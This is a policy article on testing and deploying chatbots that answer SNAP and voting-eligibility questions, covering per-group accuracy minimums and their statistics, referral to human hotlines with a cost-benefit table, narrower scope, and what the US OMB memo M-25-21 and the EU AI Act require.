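Which chatbot people can afford also matters. Vals AI points out that many of the best models cost money, which puts them out of reach of many people who need SNAP. On its October 2026 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 ranked first and cost $3.95 per test, while MiMo V2.6 Pro scored eight points lower and cost 8 cents. Claude Opus 5 also took about 30 minutes of working time per question, compared with an hour in a phone queue.

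### Minimum scores, referral and narrower scope

An agency or company that finds a gap in its chatbot's accuracy can refuse to release it until every group's score passes a minimum.

The main difficulty is statistical. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 90 percent and the test has 100 questions for each of the four groups. A chatbot whose true accuracy is exactly 90 percent for everyone has a 58 percent chance of passing for any one group, but only about a 12 percent chance of passing for all four. A developer could also keep retesting until the chatbot passed by luck. It would be fairer to use new questions each time and require the lower end of each group's confidence interval to meet a somewhat lower minimum. Another drawback is that when a chatbot fails for one group, everyone else has to wait for a tool that might already work well for them.

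A single minimum also counts all errors equally. For voting, the deployer should set a separate cap on false yeses, in which the chatbot tells an ineligible person that they can vote. Verifying a low cap takes many questions. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-yes rate is below 1 percent, a chatbot needs to answer about 300 questions about ineligible voters without one false yes.

The deployer could instead release the chatbot and have it refer certain people to a human. If a user mentions a conviction, a guardian or a pending asylum claim, the chatbot would give a phone number rather than an answer. This avoids most of the wrong answers, but people with the hardest cases get slower service.

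Whether people benefit from being referred to a human depends on how many of them reach one. Suppose the chatbot would answer 80 of 100 guardianship questions correctly and 20 wrongly. If it refers all 100 people instead, 50 get through to a human who is right 95 percent of the time, and the other 50 give up.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 80 | 20 | 0 |
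| Referral | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |

Referral prevents 17.5 wrong answers but also 32.5 correct ones. It is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.9 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, both compared with getting no answer. That could easily be true for a question about voting under guardianship. It is less likely to be true when someone with a burglary conviction asks whether to apply for SNAP, because the safe answer is to apply.

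So a deployer should decide when to refer users based on how much harm an error could do, not on the user's label. A rule that refers everyone who mentions a conviction would send away people whose convictions aren't relevant to their question and miss people who never mention theirs. A good compromise is to give a conditional answer followed by the phone number.

General chatbots need information about where to send people. Vals AI suggests that states publish an llms.txt file, a short text file that lists a site's authoritative pages for language models and specifies when they should direct users to a hotline instead of guessing. Only Maryland and one other state or territory have one. Publishing the file costs a state almost nothing, but models don't have to follow it, and more referrals will lengthen hotline queues unless the state also hires staff.

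The remaining option is to narrow the chatbot's scope. Vals AI recommends chatbots that cover, for example, a single state and draw on the agency's internal manuals. That should reduce mistakes about local rules while still serving everyone in the state. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps use a chatbot only for less consequential questions, and not for the most consequential ones, such as eligibility.

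Limiting the subjects that an agency's chatbot covers can also hide errors from the agency. If the chatbot declines questions about immigration status, people may take them to a general chatbot that makes more errors. The agency should therefore test how the main public chatbots answer the questions that its own declines.

### What US and EU rules require

Official rules create only partial pressure to test AI separately for different groups of people. The main US guidance is M-25-21, a 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB) that directs federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact AI". Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* summarises the definition as including AI that significantly affects access to critical government services. According to Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, agencies must test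 such systems before deployment in a way that simulates expected real-world outcomes, and must mitigate unlawful discrimination.

Testing by group would be a natural way to meet those duties, but the memo does not appear to require it explicitly, and it sets no minimum accuracy for any group. Agencies also decide which of their uses are high-impact, as the Office of Personnel Management repeats in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. For eligibility questions, the memo's biggest limit is that it binds only federal agencies. State agencies decide who gets SNAP, state and local officials run elections, and private companies run the chatbots that most people use.

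The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write instructions that state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific groups on which it will be used, according to the European Commission's *Article 13*. The law firm CMS notes that training and testing data must also have suitable statistical properties for those groups, where applicable. Both qualifiers leave room to dispute when the requirements apply.

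These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act, and the rules for this category of high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Systems that public authorities already use by then generally have until August 2030 to comply.

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the category covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives two chatbot examples. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application is high-risk because its answers influence the decision. A chatbot that only retrieves facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt as long as the case handler reviews them. These examples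 could change. The Commission published its guidelines on these categories as drafts in May 2026, with comments open until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

A general chatbot that a refugee consults at home probably falls outside the category, because no authority is using it to evaluate an application. Even for systems in the category, the Act doesn't list the groups that a provider has to report on, so a provider could publish accuracy by age and sex and leave out people under guardianship.
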